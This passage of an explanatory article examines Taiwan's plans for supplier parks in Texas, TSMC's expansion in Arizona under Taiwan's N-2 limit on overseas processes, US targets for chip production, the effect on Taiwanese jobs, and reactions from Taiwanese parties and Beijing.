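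| It stays at home, and American orders double to 80 | 140 | 0 |

The last outcome is the best for Taiwanese factories, but the two sides disagree about whether it is realistic. Supporters of the parks expect American customers to demand local supply, so a firm that stayed in Taiwan would lose orders to a foreign rival. Customers are more likely to demand local supply if the US government taxes imported parts heavily, and less likely if it exempts them. A customer may want local supply for only some products, such as heavy racks, and continue to import connectors from Taiwan.

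The two sides also disagree about whether companies are choosing freely. At the opening of Wistron's plant, Nvidia's Jensen Huang said that Taiwanese companies invest in the United States out of partnership and commercial interest, and that Washington does not need to coerce Taiwan. Bodeen reported that President Lai Ching-te and TSMC gave a similar account in 2025, attributing the Arizona expansion to customer demand. Huang's company benefits from having suppliers nearby, and Lai needs good relations with Washington, so neither is neutral. Demand for AI hardware is real, but companies also face the threat of tariffs.

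Taiwan's government is also making it easier for firms to go abroad. It backs loans for factories in the United States. 三立新聞網 reported that Kung said in September that large companies would bring small ones into overseas parks, which would lower the cost of entry. Some of the firms that accept this help would have gone anyway, but others might have spent the money in Taiwan.

The government is also preparing industrial land in Taiwan. Construction of the Baipu Industrial Park in Kaohsiung, in southern Taiwan, began on 21 September 2026. Focus Taiwan's *New Kaohsiung industrial park to bolster semiconductor sector* (2026) reports that Lai said the park would strengthen the chip industry's local network and balance development between north and south. The Baipu park and the supplier park in Pingtung give small firms an alternative to Texas. The strongest evidence of expansion would be that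 firms moving into the Texas park also kept investing and hiring in Taiwan.

### Taiwan's limits on its newest processes

Taiwan also tries to keep the most advanced chipmaking at home. After TSMC added $100 billion to its American plans in July 2026, the cabinet said it would work to keep the company's most advanced technology in Taiwan, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan* (2026). In September, Wu Cheng-wen of the National Science and Technology Council said the policy of keeping TSMC's research rooted in Taiwan would never change, SETN reported.

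Officials have described the limit on overseas production as "N-2", meaning a fab abroad should use a process at least two generations behind the newest one in Taiwan. An earlier version, N-1, required a gap of one generation. Whether TSMC's Arizona site will meet the N-2 limit depends on what counts as a generation. TSMC plans to start 3-nanometre production there in the third quarter of 2027. Its next process is 2-nanometre, followed by A16, a variant that delivers power through the back of the chip. If A16 is in production by then and counts as a new generation, Arizona will be two generations behind. If A16 is only a version of the 2-nanometre process, the gap will be one generation.

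TSMC's longer-term plans are harder to reconcile with N-2. The company plans to make chips in Arizona with processes from N4 (4-nanometre) to A14 (1.4-nanometre), according to 三立新聞網's *張忠謀圓夢！台積亞利桑那5廠動土 黃仁勳也來祝賀*. If A14 production starts in Taiwan in 2028, as planned, and in Arizona in 2030, TSMC would have to introduce two more generations in Taiwan in those two years to keep the required gap. Each generation has recently taken the company two to three years. A14 production in Arizona would have to start later, or the government would have to relax the limit.

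The delay between TSMC starting to make a type of chip in Taiwan and starting to make it in Arizona may also be shrinking. It will be nearly five years for 3-nanometre chips, which TSMC began making in Taiwan in late 2022, but could be only two years for 1.4-nanometre chips.

Taiwan has a stronger hold on research. In 2025 TSMC had 10,000 employees developing 1-nanometre chips, and it said its American plans would not affect its work in Taiwan. But it also plans a research centre in Arizona, so some research will take place abroad.

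N-2 applies to chipmaking processes, so it would not stop a maker of cooling parts from taking its newest designs to Texas. A separate government list of protected technologies includes key gases, chemicals and equipment for processes of 14 nanometres and below. The list is mainly meant to prevent the theft of trade secrets, and a supplier could still invest abroad with approval.

### How much production does Washington want?

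In September 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, suggested that Taiwan was considering moving half of its chip supply chain to the United States in return for "some kind of security guarantee". Vice Premier Cheng Li-chiun replied that the two sides had not discussed the idea in that round of trade talks and that "we will not agree to such a condition", according to Ars Technica's *Taiwan rejects Trump’s demand to shift 50% of chip manufacturing into US* (2025). Eric Chu, then chairman of the KMT, the main opposition party, also rejected it and said nobody should hollow out the silicon shield.

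Under the silicon shield, the United States protects Taiwan because it needs the island's factories. Lutnick's bargain would make that protection depend on an American promise instead. If a later president abandoned the promise, Taiwan could not quickly bring the factories back.

American officials have continued to set targets. In January 2026, after the two governments reached their trade deal, Lutnick spoke of bringing 40 percent of Taiwan's chip supply chain to the United States. Cheng called that impossible. On 1 July Trump said TSMC's expansion in Arizona would help raise the American share of the chip market to 50 percent, and in October he said the United States would soon make half the world's chips, according to 观察者网's *特朗普透露与魏哲家通话* (2026). He justifies the policy by claiming that Taiwan "stole" the American chip industry, a claim he repeated on CNBC in November, 三立新聞網 reported.

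These targets refer to different totals. Suppose the world makes 100 units of advanced chips and Taiwan makes 90 of them. Moving half of Taiwan's production would take 45 units from the island. If world production instead doubled to 200 and the United States made half of it, Taiwan could still make 95 of the remaining 100. Its share would fall from 90 percent to less than half, but its output would rise slightly. That would ease fears about jobs but not about the shield, which depends on whether customers have another source.

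#### TSMC's plants in Taiwan and Arizona

Kung responded to Trump's July target by saying that TSMC had 16 plants under construction or planned in Taiwan, including advanced packaging plants, and that the United States could never reach that number however much it built, according to TechNews' *經長：台積電在台灣將建 16 座廠，美國怎麼蓋都達不到* (2026). Focus Taiwan's *U.S. unlikely to match TSMC's Taiwan production capacity* (2026) also reported his claim.

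Kung's comparison is weaker now than when he made it. Two weeks later, TSMC enlarged its American plans, which now include about ten fabs and two packaging plants in Arizona. That total of about 12 is three-quarters of Kung's figure of 16 for Taiwan, and a site in Texas would add more. Kung is probably still right about total capacity, because his figure left out the many fabs TSMC already runs in Taiwan, while the American total includes the one already operating. But the number of buildings is a weak measure of capacity, since one fab can process several times as many wafers as another.

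#### Jobs

Taiwan had 2.962 million manufacturing jobs in October 2026, after the number fell four months in a row. The *United Daily News*, a Taiwanese newspaper, cited the decline in a commentary arguing that the AI boom had left the rest of the economy behind. It said the technology industry accounted for only about 12 percent of employment.

The Texas park cannot have caused that decline, because it has not been built yet. Its direct effect would be small. If 100 tenants each moved 50 jobs out of Taiwan, the island would lose 5,000 jobs, or less than 0.2 percent of its manufacturing employment. The loss would matter more if those workers were experienced engineers whom the remaining factories could not replace.

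### Reactions in Taiwan and Beijing

Most of the Taiwanese debate has been about TSMC, not the Texas park. Lu asked the question three months before Kung announced the park, and the newspaper commentary in November followed reports that TSMC might build a fab in Texas. The KMT's objections to TSMC's plans therefore don't show that the party opposes helping small suppliers, many of which want to follow their customers.

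Beijing has also concentrated on TSMC. At a press briefing on 21 October, five days after the park announcement, Zhang Han, a spokesperson for China's Taiwan Affairs Office, accused Taiwan's ruling Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) of squandering an industry that generations had built. The remarks that 观察者网 published do not mention the park.

The office had made similar accusations in July. One spokesperson called TSMC's American investment a "token of allegiance" to Washington, and Zhang said the DPP was damaging people's livelihoods as well as the industry's future, according to 钛媒体's *台积电将在美国亚利桑那州加码投资1000亿美元，国台办：受害的不仅是产业未来*.

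On 2 December another spokesperson, Zhu Fenglian, said that moving advanced chip production abroad was a necessary step towards hollowing out the industry, according to CCTV News' *国台办：民进党当局持续“跪美卖台”，牺牲台产业利益* (2026). Zhu was answering a question about TSMC's possible $22.6 billion project in Texas.

Beijing's warnings that the park would hollow out Taiwan's industry are weak evidence about the island's economy. China wants to separate Taiwan from the United States, and it has no interest in preserving an industry that is supposed to deter it from attacking. Some Taiwanese critics also worry about hollowing out, but they do so because they want the island to remain too important to attack.

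Taiwan's legislature can debate the parks when the cabinet submits the 2026 trade deal, which contains the clause on them. Opposition legislators could then ask what the government expects suppliers to keep in Taiwan in return for its help.
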